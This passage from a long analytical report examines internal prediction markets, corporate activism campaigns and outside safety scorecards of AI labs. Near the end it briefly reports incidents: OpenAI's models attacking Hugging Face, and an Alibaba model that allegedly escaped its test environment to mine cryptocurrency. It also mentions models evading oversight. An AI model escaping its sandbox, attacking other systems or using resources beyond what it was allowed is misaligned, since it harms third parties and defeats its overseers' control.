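Yagudin and colleagues put more weight on cost. A forecast is valuable only if it improves a decision. If a manager would launch a product on the same day whether the chance of trouble was 30% or 60%, knowing the correct figure is worth nothing. Forecasts also take up staff time. If 20 employees who cost between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the answer costs between $1,000 and $40,000. The report roughly estimates that the time Google's staff spent trading cost $1.5 million, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million.

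A forecaster at the Swift Centre, which sells briefings by experienced forecasters, makes a similar case in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. Traders need narrow questions with indisputable answers, such as whether North Korea will test a certain kind of missile by October, but leaders want to know how worried they should be about North Korea. On this view, forecasters flatter themselves when they blame office politics for companies dropping these tools. The forecaster says an internal project normally costs six figures or more, and advises even enthusiastic leaders against one.

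Sempere observes that companies buy software that forecasts sales and supply, which they presumably wouldn't do if managers disliked accurate forecasts. This is a good point against the broadest version of Hanson's theory, but a program that predicts sales from past data doesn't reveal that half the staff think the boss's plan will fail. Sempere and his co-authors disagreed about how much to infer from companies' decisions to abandon the markets. They were much more confident that the markets had failed to catch on than about why.

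Schwarz and Cowgill mostly blame the way they sold their markets. Prophit's team sought as many users and as much publicity as possible. Cowgill now thinks they should have sold it to decision-makers the way companies sell business software, with plenty of consulting for each use. Schwarz knew this advice and ran trials for one division after another, but admits he put too little effort into finding out what managers needed. Hanson partly agreed with them in a conversation with Open Philanthropy, saying that decision-makers don't always know how to act on forecasts. He recommended conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen under each option. A lab could ask how many serious failures to expect if it released a model now, and how many if it waited three months. But Schwarz notes in Asterisk that the public forecasting site Metaculus has tried conditional questions, and decision-makers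 haven't adopted them.

These explanations overlap because a tool can be worthwhile for a company but not for the manager who has to introduce it. Google might have saved a lot of money by buying the right number of computers, but the supply-chain managers would have had to deal with the disruption and would have received little of the benefit. With better salesmanship, the tool's advocates might have found a benefit for these managers, or might only have learned sooner that there wasn't one.

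### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If managers don't want to know, they should be more likely to close a market after it produces bad news. The four closures fit this prediction, but they are hard to interpret unless we know how many markets predicted trouble and stayed open, or closed without embarrassing anybody, as Prophit did. A useful study would compare closure rates after good and bad forecasts across all the companies that ever ran a market, including those whose trials nobody wrote up.

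Another test is to compare markets on different subjects. A market on commodity prices costs about as much to run as one on the company's own deadlines, but it embarrasses nobody inside the company. If cost is the main obstacle, companies should drop both kinds at similar rates. Koch's market on outside events ran for nearly five years in the available data, which slightly supports Hanson's view. But it had only 57 traders, so it would have taken up much less of the company's time than Google's did.

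It also matters who wants the forecast. In *The Emergence of Prediction Markets Within Business Firms*, Rhode recalls a Microsoft market in which programmers bet on whether their team would meet its project manager's deadline. The project manager's superiors had set it up. If leaders keep markets that expose their subordinates but close those that expose themselves, embarrassment is the obstacle to wider use. If they lose interest in both kinds, the forecasts probably weren't useful enough.

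AI could soon provide a better test, because it makes forecasts much cheaper without making companies more willing to hear bad news. If companies start using AI to forecast whether they will meet their own deadlines, and act on the results, then cost probably held them back before. If they use AI to forecast sales and competitors but avoid questions about their leaders' favourite projects, Hanson's explanation will look stronger.

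Researchers could test the third explanation by giving every division a market and randomly assigning half of them a consultant to help managers connect the forecasts to particular decisions. The experiment would need many companies. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to randomly choose which of Google's goals got a market, to see whether having one changed the result, but there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

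For now, high costs and poor selling explain Google's history better than a general fear of the truth does. Its executives tolerated public bets against their own goals for years, and most managers supported Gleangen but wouldn't pay for it. Inertia may explain part of this, since a market needs a new routine. American cities rarely adopted messages they had not sent before, even when those messages were successful. Hanson's explanation is more convincing for the few projects on which a leader's reputation depends, which are also the projects where an independent forecast would be most valuable.

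### Forecasting at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has an internal prediction market too. Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it in 2024 and said it had a "focus on decision-makers", as Cowgill had recommended. *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, December 2025) cites a report by the technology publication The Information that both Google and Anthropic had built markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team would finish a project. It doesn't report how accurate these markets are or whether they have changed a decision. Google's early traders were most overoptimistic on questions about deadlines.

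Meta's recent project is closer to Prophit's original purpose. TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026) describes an app that Mark Zuckerberg told a small team to build that summer. Employees are testing it with play money as a product for Meta to launch, not as a way to advise its leaders.

Outside prediction markets have given the labs a reason to be wary of internal ones. In December 2025, four accounts on the betting site Polymarket together made more than $13,000 by correctly predicting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th, and The Information reported suspicions that such accounts had inside knowledge. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with outside prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. An internal market could make this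 problem worse, since anyone who saw its price for a release date could use it to bet elsewhere. A lab can reduce the risk by letting fewer people see the market, but the market then collects less knowledge.

Outsiders can make forecasts without a lab's permission, but accuracy alone has rarely been enough to get people to listen. Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writes in Asterisk that the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. He also found the public betting markets on AI too low in quality to help anyone make a decision. Many are bets on which company will have the top-rated model in a given week, settled by a popularity vote among users.

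A lab's leaders may be more willing to read forecasts about rivals than other kinds, but these forecasts could make the lab less careful. If the leaders learn that a competitor will probably release a stronger model in three months, they may cut their own testing short. A forecast of whether the lab's safeguards will be ready in time would do more for safety, but the leaders would have more reason to ignore it because it would expose their own plans to criticism.

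## Studies of outside campaigns in other industries

Campaigners sometimes change what a company does without convincing its leaders of anything, by making it more damaging for the company to refuse a demand than to meet it. This can get around the limits on cheap talk, because lab leaders who learn nothing from a campaigner's recommendation may still worry about bad publicity. Researchers have studied how often outsiders get what they ask for in consumer boycotts, private talks between companies and their shareholders, and campaigns for farm animals.

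### Boycotts

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined corporate boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 listed firms in the sample (37%) conceded to the campaigners' demands. King later wrote in *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Businesses Socially Responsible?* that about a quarter of boycotts with some national coverage win a public concession. Both figures leave out boycotts that no national newspaper covered, which probably won concessions less often, because companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention. This effect was stronger for companies whose reputation had recently declined.

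Boycotts hurt a company's reputation, and sometimes its share price, but they rarely work by reducing sales. In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King points out that the people who join a boycott may never have been customers, as when animal-rights activists boycott KFC. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) found that the initial fall in share price depended more on which company the campaigners chose than on how they campaigned. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage but had no effect on the share price. Large firms were more vulnerable, while firms with spare resources were less vulnerable.

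Many of the demands were narrow. In May 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. Other companies respond with good works that campaigners didn't ask for. King gives the example of a company accused of using sweatshops that donates more to charities at home but does little about working conditions.

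Pressure may also change how a company is organised. Kellogg Insight describes a study in which King and his co-authors followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. The firms activists targeted most often were the most likely to make early responses that led to wider reforms later. These included setting up a board committee on social responsibility and publishing regular reports on the subject. A permanent committee could affect many later decisions, so this is some of the best evidence that pressure can affect a company's decision-making. But activists tend to target large and prominent companies, which might have set up such committees anyway.

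### Private talks with shareholders

In *Active ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) analysed the records of one large investor that asked American companies to change their environmental, social or governance practices. The investor used letters, emails, phone calls, conversations with managers and its shareholder votes, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2015). The records cover 2,152 attempts at 613 listed companies between 1999 and 2009. They counted an attempt as successful only if the company made the change.

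In a summary of the study, Karakaş (2015) reports that 18% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate was 24% on governance and 13% on environmental and social issues. Successful attempts took two or three rounds of contact and, on average, almost a year and a half. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect, the capacity to make the change and plenty of room for improvement. They were also more likely to agree if the investor had succeeded with them before, or worked with other investors and interested groups, especially on environmental and social issues.

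Governance demands concern how a company is run, so they are closer to decision quality than a demand to drop an advertisement is. Encouragingly, they succeeded more often. Two years after successful attempts of all kinds, the companies also had weaker rules protecting managers from shareholders, as measured by an index. Weakening those rules makes managers easier to challenge, but it doesn't show that anyone weighs evidence more carefully.

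The investor may also have been asking for things that were good for business. In the year after the first contact, shares in companies that agreed rose 7.1% more than those of similar-sized companies, while the market didn't react to failed requests. The companies that agreed may have been about to improve anyway. If the changes did cause the gains, the investor's requests served the owners' own goals, much as the consultants' advice did in India. Karakaş suggests that cost may explain why environmental and social demands depended more on a company's reputation and its capacity to change.

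### Promises about hens

Animal-welfare groups have persuaded thousands of companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. The groups usually start with private meetings and turn to protests and bad publicity if a company refuses. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, count more than 2,700 companies that have made the promise and more than 1,400 that have kept it. Their employer, Open Philanthropy, funds such campaigns. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, has later figures. It also covers the Better Chicken Commitment, a more demanding promise about chickens raised for meat.

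| Promise | Deadline | Share kept by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, worldwide | 2024 | 93% |
| Cage-free eggs, worldwide | 2025 or earlier | 64% |
| Cage-free eggs, Europe | 2025 or earlier | 70% |
| Better Chicken, worldwide | 2025 or earlier | 6% |
| Better Chicken, Europe | 2025 or earlier | 35% |
| Better Chicken, North America | 2025 or earlier | 1% |

More than 1,000 cage-free promises fell due in 2025. The 64% figure includes earlier promises, which companies mostly kept, so the rate for 2025 alone must be lower. The Better Chicken Commitment has five requirements, including slower-growing breeds that cost more to raise. About three-quarters of the companies that promised to meet it by 2025 have published nothing about their progress.

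Companies that missed the cage-free egg deadline blamed weak demand, high prices and short supply. Bollard and Buckland doubt these explanations. In 2025, cage-free eggs cost American producers 19 cents more per dozen than caged eggs, but a Target shop in Chicago charged $1.70 more. In Michigan, where the law bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for what it charged for caged eggs in Chicago. The Humane League (2026), which campaigns on the issue, reports that Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey have reached 100% cage-free eggs, so at least some large companies could make the switch.

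Head offices also had trouble enforcing their own promises. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reports that in several markets, franchised hotels were 20 to 50 percentage points behind the hotels that the same chains managed directly. This looks like control loss, and it means that campaigners may still have more to do after they persuade a chief executive.

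These figures show how many promises companies kept, not how many campaigns won a promise. Nobody has a full record of which companies campaigners approached and what tactics they used. The evidence that campaigns caused the promises is mostly timing, since many companies announced promises just after campaigners targeted them and few did so when campaigning paused. The evidence that the promises helped hens is better. Rethink Priorities compared 44 countries over 13 years and estimated that each extra promise in a country raised the share of hens in cage-free housing by 0.035 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, a hundred promises would add 3.5 points. *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, a paper on the same study, says the estimate accounts for new laws and bird flu, and that the researchers also tested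 whether growth in cage-free housing had led to the promises instead.

### What campaigners ask for

Most of these demands were easy to check. Outsiders could see whether Toyota had withdrawn the advertisement, but if Jackson had asked the company to think more carefully about race, they couldn't have known whether it had complied. Campaigners rarely make demands about how a company thinks, so their successes provide little evidence about whether pressure can improve its reasoning.

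People who want an AI lab to reason better could demand something visible that tends to accompany good reasoning, such as publishing safety test results before each release. But the lab might publish the results without reasoning any better. A company that stops buying eggs from caged hens helps hens whatever its motives, whereas published test results make people safer only if the lab or outsiders use them.

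### How a campaign changes the balance inside a company

Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied how a campaign affected decisions inside the companies it targeted. In 1980s Germany, environmentalists, feminists and religious conservatives opposed genetic engineering, which they compared to nuclear power and Nazi eugenics. The researchers examined six leading drug companies between 1980 and 1990, using press coverage, company documents and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

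The campaign failed by the usual measures. It didn't start a consumer boycott, the companies' main shareholders rebuffed it, and the law that parliament eventually passed allowed most of what the campaign opposed. Executives rejected its arguments in private as well as in public. Yet by the early 1990s, Hoechst had a $37 million biotechnology plant sitting idle in Frankfurt, and several of the companies had moved biotechnology work abroad.

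The campaign had weakened the people inside the companies who supported biotechnology. An executive who kept promoting an unpopular technology risked losing influence over other decisions. A former head of research recalled that some scientists didn't tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise them. Opponents inside the companies could now cite the public's ethical objections. These opponents included chemists who feared that the new methods would make their expertise less valuable, and the heads of chemical divisions, who competed with the drug divisions for money.

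Activists also made biotechnology a riskier investment by filing objections to building permits and going to court. In the state of Hesse, a Green minister blocked Hoechst's permits, which a later government restored. Approval took a few months for Boehringer Mannheim in Bavaria, but four years or more for Hoechst in Frankfurt. One executive's rule of thumb was that a year's delay cuts a drug's total return by 30%. Suppose a biotechnology project would earn 100 without delay and a chemical plant would earn 80. A board that expects a year's delay values the biotechnology project at 70 and chooses the chemical plant, even if all its members think the activists are wrong.

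Companies that made only drugs could not choose a chemical plant over a biotechnology project. Two of them, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, saw biotechnology as the future of their industry, compared each biotechnology project mainly with other biotechnology projects, and launched new products in the 1990s. Bayer, Hoechst and BASF, which also made chemicals, were less successful. But the movement against biotechnology was also weak in the areas where the two specialists were based, and six companies are too few to separate the effect of specialisation from that of weak local opposition. Schering's history suggests specialisation did matter. Based in Berlin, a centre of the movement, Schering largely stayed out of commercial biotechnology while it still had several chemical businesses. After new managers refocused it on drugs in 1989, it bought two American biotechnology companies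 despite continuing local opposition.

The German campaign changed executives' decisions without improving decision quality. Executives responded to delays and bad publicity, not to better evidence about the technology's safety. An activist told the researchers that some protests had little scientific support and that companies had probably "got a harsher treatment than they deserved". Such pressure can stop a good project as easily as a bad one, so its value depends on whether the campaigners are right.

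### How campaigners choose their targets

Success rates from past campaigns can't be applied directly to companies that nobody has targeted, because campaigners tend to choose companies that are likely to give in. Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies would each give in to a campaign 50% of the time, and the other 80 would each give in 5% of the time. Campaigners who targeted the 20 easiest companies and ten of the others would succeed 35% of the time on average, but they would succeed only 5% of the time against the 70 companies they didn't target.

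The investor that Dimson and colleagues studied was more likely to approach companies that depended on their reputations, which were also more likely to agree. Faunalytics warns that early successes often come from the most willing companies and that the last holdouts may be far more expensive to win over. Campaigners also choose targets for other reasons. The German activists wanted large, recognisable companies with buildings to protest outside, and King notes that the most visible companies may not be the worst offenders. AI labs are visible and care about their reputations, so they share some features with companies that give in, but it is harder to tell how much a campaign would be asking them to give up.

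### Whether the lessons carry over to AI labs

Supporters of corporate campaigns against AI labs argue that similar tactics have worked in very different movements. Besides the egg campaigns, they cite pressure on Starbucks to buy Fair Trade coffee and activists who disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs. In their view, some groups would offer a lab help and others would threaten it with bad publicity, as happened with food companies. They also suggest starting with companies that lag on safety, which could spread good practice and ease the leading labs' fear of losing ground to careless rivals.

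A campaigner who moved from animal welfare to AI raised the main objection. In their experience, a company gives in when it expects holding out to cost at least as much as agreeing. For a food company, the cost of agreeing is small and predictable. A chain that uses ten million dozen eggs a year would pay $1.9 million more at an extra 19 cents a dozen, and a moderate campaign might threaten a larger loss. A lab that believes it is racing to build a hugely valuable technology may see no upper limit to the cost of falling behind. If it thinks a three-month delay would cost $1 billion, campaigners have to threaten a loss of about that size.

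Supporters reply that small disruptions also hurt a lab more during a race, which gives campaigners more power. The former animal-welfare campaigner was eventually persuaded by this. It is a good argument if campaigners can slow a lab down, as the German activists did by contesting building permits. Bad publicity alone doesn't delay a training run, but it could make skilled researchers less willing to work at a lab. That may be the most promising route, although German workers and their union leaders mostly saw the activists as a threat to their jobs.

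The German study suggests another reason to doubt that outside campaigns would work on AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the specialist drug companies, because advanced AI is their core business and they have no equivalent of a chemical division to invest in instead. Google has many other businesses, but when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Google treated it as an emergency. A campaign to make any of these companies stop building advanced models would therefore probably fail. Campaigners have a better chance if the lab has an easy alternative within AI, such as delaying one risky feature and releasing the rest of the product. Even then, the lab might do what Hoechst did and move the work somewhere it attracts less opposition.

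Two other differences matter less than they seem to. First, customers have few substitutes for the best models, whereas shoppers can easily switch to cage-free eggs. This matters less than whether journalists cover the dispute, because boycotts rarely work through lost sales. Second, labs with large private funding have no public share price for a boycott to damage and no ordinary shareholders to press them. This applies less to Google, whose parent is listed, and will apply less to Anthropic once it sells shares to the public. Even then, an investor's vote would count for less at Anthropic than at most listed companies, because a trust elects most of its board.

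Campaigners also need a demand specific enough to check. Food companies gladly promised to "strive" for animal welfare but resisted promises that named a standard. When campaigners wanted slower-growing chickens but didn't yet know which breeds were best, they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds an independent certifier later approved. A lab could promise to run whatever safety tests an independent body approves and publish the results. This would let campaigners make a firm demand before researchers agree on the right tests, but its value would depend heavily on who ran the body. King found that when rating schemes compete, companies favour those with looser standards, and that businesses have increasingly set up such schemes themselves.

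## Scorecards and public criticism of AI labs

Several outside groups grade AI labs on safety, which they can do without the labs' permission. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of its report card, covers nine companies.

### The AI Safety Index

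The index has 37 indicators in six domains. They range from whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities to whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports, and send each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about, and decide for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains.

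The table shows how the grades have changed. The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
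| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The letter grades exaggerate some changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in the latest edition, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 and scored higher than it had a year before. Of the seven companies in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions, six improved, by an average of 0.18, while xAI fell by 0.58, so the average for all seven rose only from 1.40 to 1.47.

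Score changes this small may come from revisions to the index. The latest edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. If the new indicators lowered a company's grade in their domain by one full letter, its overall score would fall by 0.17 even if the company had not changed its behaviour.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. It was the first time xAI hadn't answered since the index began. The indicators include whether a company answered the survey and whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A grade therefore partly measures how willing a company is to work with the institute and agree with it.

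Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members are well known for worrying about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify, since their customers choose the safety controls. A lab that expects this panel to grade everyone harshly will learn little from a low grade. It can learn more from its rank, because the panel has no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to Google DeepMind. Mistral could fairly doubt that the panel is as neutral towards companies like itself.

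### The retreat from pause pledges

The July 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor doesn't apply similar ones. In the panel's view, Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

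The overall grades hardly reflect this change, which was probably the most important of the year. Anthropic's score was almost the same as a year earlier, and its framework still earned the highest grade in that domain, a B−. One reviewer nevertheless wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The panel may have given Anthropic credit for improvements such as a commitment to let outsiders check whether it follows its own procedures.

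A lab can weaken a pledge without changing its conduct. If it would never have paused alone, dropping a pledge to do so only reveals its real policy. But employees who want to stop a release then lose a written commitment they could cite.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

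OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero can mean that a company has poor security or that it keeps good security secret. The companies had promised to protect their weights but hadn't promised to publish how they did it. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically. The average for the eight that do make them was 84%.

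The wording of the promises made scoring harder. For example, the companies agreed to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and only Google and Inflection earned that point. Two researchers scored each item separately. They agreed at first on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

These results can't show what the commitments achieved. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would want to tell customers that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, especially anything they wouldn't have done otherwise.

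### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined a narrower set of promises. The researchers, most of whom worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They ignored everything else the companies had published, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

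Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Low scores were likely, since the standard comes from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. A fairer benchmark is the score a company could reach by copying its peers. Suppose one company scores 60% and 10% on two criteria, and another scores 20% and 50%. Each averages 35%, but either could reach 55% by copying the other on its weaker criterion. A company that copied the best provision for each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median.

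The largest gap was in governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most described no executive responsible for managing risk. Other industries have established ways of doing both, so a lack of research is a poor excuse for these gaps, though it is a better one for a company that can't yet say how it would control a model trying to evade oversight.

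G42, an Emirati company, came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. They may have favoured their own work, or G42 may have scored well because it asked for help from the people who knew the criteria best. The second explanation would fit the field experiments, in which organisations that invited outsiders in got more from them, but it would show only that outsiders can improve a document.

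xAI shows how far documents and conduct can differ. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained the thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although it had committed to sharing the results.

The scorecards mostly agree about which companies lead, though they cover different periods.

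| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | White House promises, 2024 | Safety frameworks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 out of 4.3 | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 77% | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67% | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | did not sign | 16% |

Meta and Google DeepMind score almost the same on their frameworks but far apart on the index, which also counts research and test reports. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's good framework score to clearer written commitments on how it models threats and monitors released products. A lab can therefore raise its score either by doing more or by writing firmer commitments, and the second is usually easier.

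### A scorecard run by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 to score the labs on what they were doing about catastrophic risks. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* described it as one person's unfunded work. Stein-Perlman rebuilt the site in May 2025 but was still uneasy about the scores, and *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* described the site as mostly "a collection of information". When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, the answer was that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

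In June 2025, Stein-Perlman also published detailed criticism on the site, arguing that the labs' test reports mostly didn't support their claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By late August, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that their safeguards would prevent this. The labs had moved towards Stein-Perlman's position, but their models had also become more capable, and the change had begun around the time the criticism appeared. Stein-Perlman also called xAI's new safety framework dreadful, and reported in *AI Lab Watch* a week later that the company hadn't replied.

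Stein-Perlman last updated the scorecard in September 2025 and then began researching where donors should give money. Stein-Perlman's profile lists the new work but no reason for the change, so the end of the project isn't evidence that it failed, though it does show how fragile such a project is. The Future of Life Institute had relied on AI Lab Watch to track the labs' safety research, and for its 2026 edition it had to add everything published since the last update.

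### Protests and open letters

Protesters have usually asked for more than better documents, but one campaign in 2025 objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a report on its safety tests. In June, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, saying that the release broke a commitment Google had made at an international summit in Seoul. In August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same complaint in an open letter. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

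In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs did too. Neither company agreed at the time. The October statement went much further and called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. The leading labs have continued to develop more capable models.

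By mid-2026, however, Hassabis had said that he would support a pause, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow down or stop. These statements are close to what Trazzi had asked for. But OpenAI made one even though neither hunger strike had targeted it, and the models' growing ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed governments in the meantime. The labs may have been reacting to that, or to public pressure in general.

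The offers also commit the labs to very little. According to the Future of Life Institute, each depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the labs has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A lab could make such an offer sincerely and never have to act on it. The offers might still help a government trying to negotiate an agreement, because the companies would find it harder to object.

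Some people who want safer AI think private cooperation achieves more than public criticism. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, Stein-Perlman posted a comment on behalf of a friend. The friend credits OpenAI's disclosures about the incident to good people inside the company and its good relations with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood. The friend contrasts OpenAI with Alibaba, which said very little after one of its models allegedly escaped its test environment and began mining cryptocurrency. The friend also says OpenAI's disclosures probably helped the case for a pause more than direct advocacy had. This is one sympathetic observer's comparison of two companies in different countries. OpenAI might also have been less willing to work with METR and Redwood if it hadn't expected public criticism for staying silent.

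### Disclosure and conduct

The scorecards have most clearly affected what companies tell the public. The institute publishes companies' survey answers in full, and the companies wouldn't have written them if it hadn't asked. The answers cover subjects labs otherwise say little about, such as how staff can report safety concerns and what ties a lab has to its outside testers. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it completed some external testing only after staff had been using the model widely internally.

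That answer gives outsiders something specific to criticise, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI now tests earlier. A lab changes its conduct when it delays a release, pays for a test it would have skipped, or gives someone veto power. None of the scorecards documents a lab doing any of these because of its score. For example, no company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help, on its main model, although the index calls for one.

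Companies with good policies sometimes behave badly. The panel judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but lowered the company's grade because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. A scorecard based only on documents would have left this out, but the index also uses news reports. These only partly solve the problem, since journalists can report only what somebody tells them.

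Outsiders can also partly observe companies' lobbying. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) describes how OpenAI, which scored highest on the White House commitments, opposed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had also lobbied against parts of the European Union's AI Act. These companies tended to resist rules that would have made their voluntary promises enforceable, though a company can reasonably support a goal and dislike a particular law.

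Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half the companies now take part, though there was little interest at first. Participation is good evidence that some people at the labs care about their grades. But answering 35 questions is far easier than delaying a product, and Tegmark gave no example of a decision the survey had changed.

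### What a rising grade can show

If a lab's grade rises after the institute criticises it, the lab may have responded to the criticism, but it may also have been preparing for new laws. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply a safety framework, and the institute notes that several labs updated theirs as legal deadlines approached. More capable models also give a lab more risks to test for and report on. Staff may also have learned what the experts look for and reported the same facts more fully.

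Comparing graded companies with ungraded ones would help show whether the index improves safety frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere publish frameworks but don't appear in the index. Researchers could score both groups' frameworks each year using Stelling and colleagues' criteria. If the graded companies gained 12 points and the others gained 9, new laws and other shared causes would probably explain most of the improvement, leaving about 3 points for the index. Even those 3 points would be doubtful, because the institute grades the companies with the most capable models, which also face more pressure from others.

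An experiment could better separate the effect of publication from the effects of laws and competition. The institute already recommends particular improvements to each company. If it identified ten gaps at each of nine companies, it could publish a random half of them and keep the rest private for a year. Laws and competition would affect both halves about equally. If companies closed 20 of the 45 published gaps and 12 of the 45 private ones, publication would probably explain the difference. The institute might be unwilling to withhold urgent problems, but it could publish all of those and randomise the rest.

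An easier test is to watch what happens after the institute adds an indicator. It began grading military work only in July 2026. If companies soon say much more about their military contracts, but no more about comparable subjects that nobody grades, that would be stronger evidence that the index influenced them. It would still be evidence about disclosure rather than conduct. To study conduct, researchers would need records of what a lab was planning before the grade came out, and outsiders could get those only with the lab's help.

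### Readers other than managers

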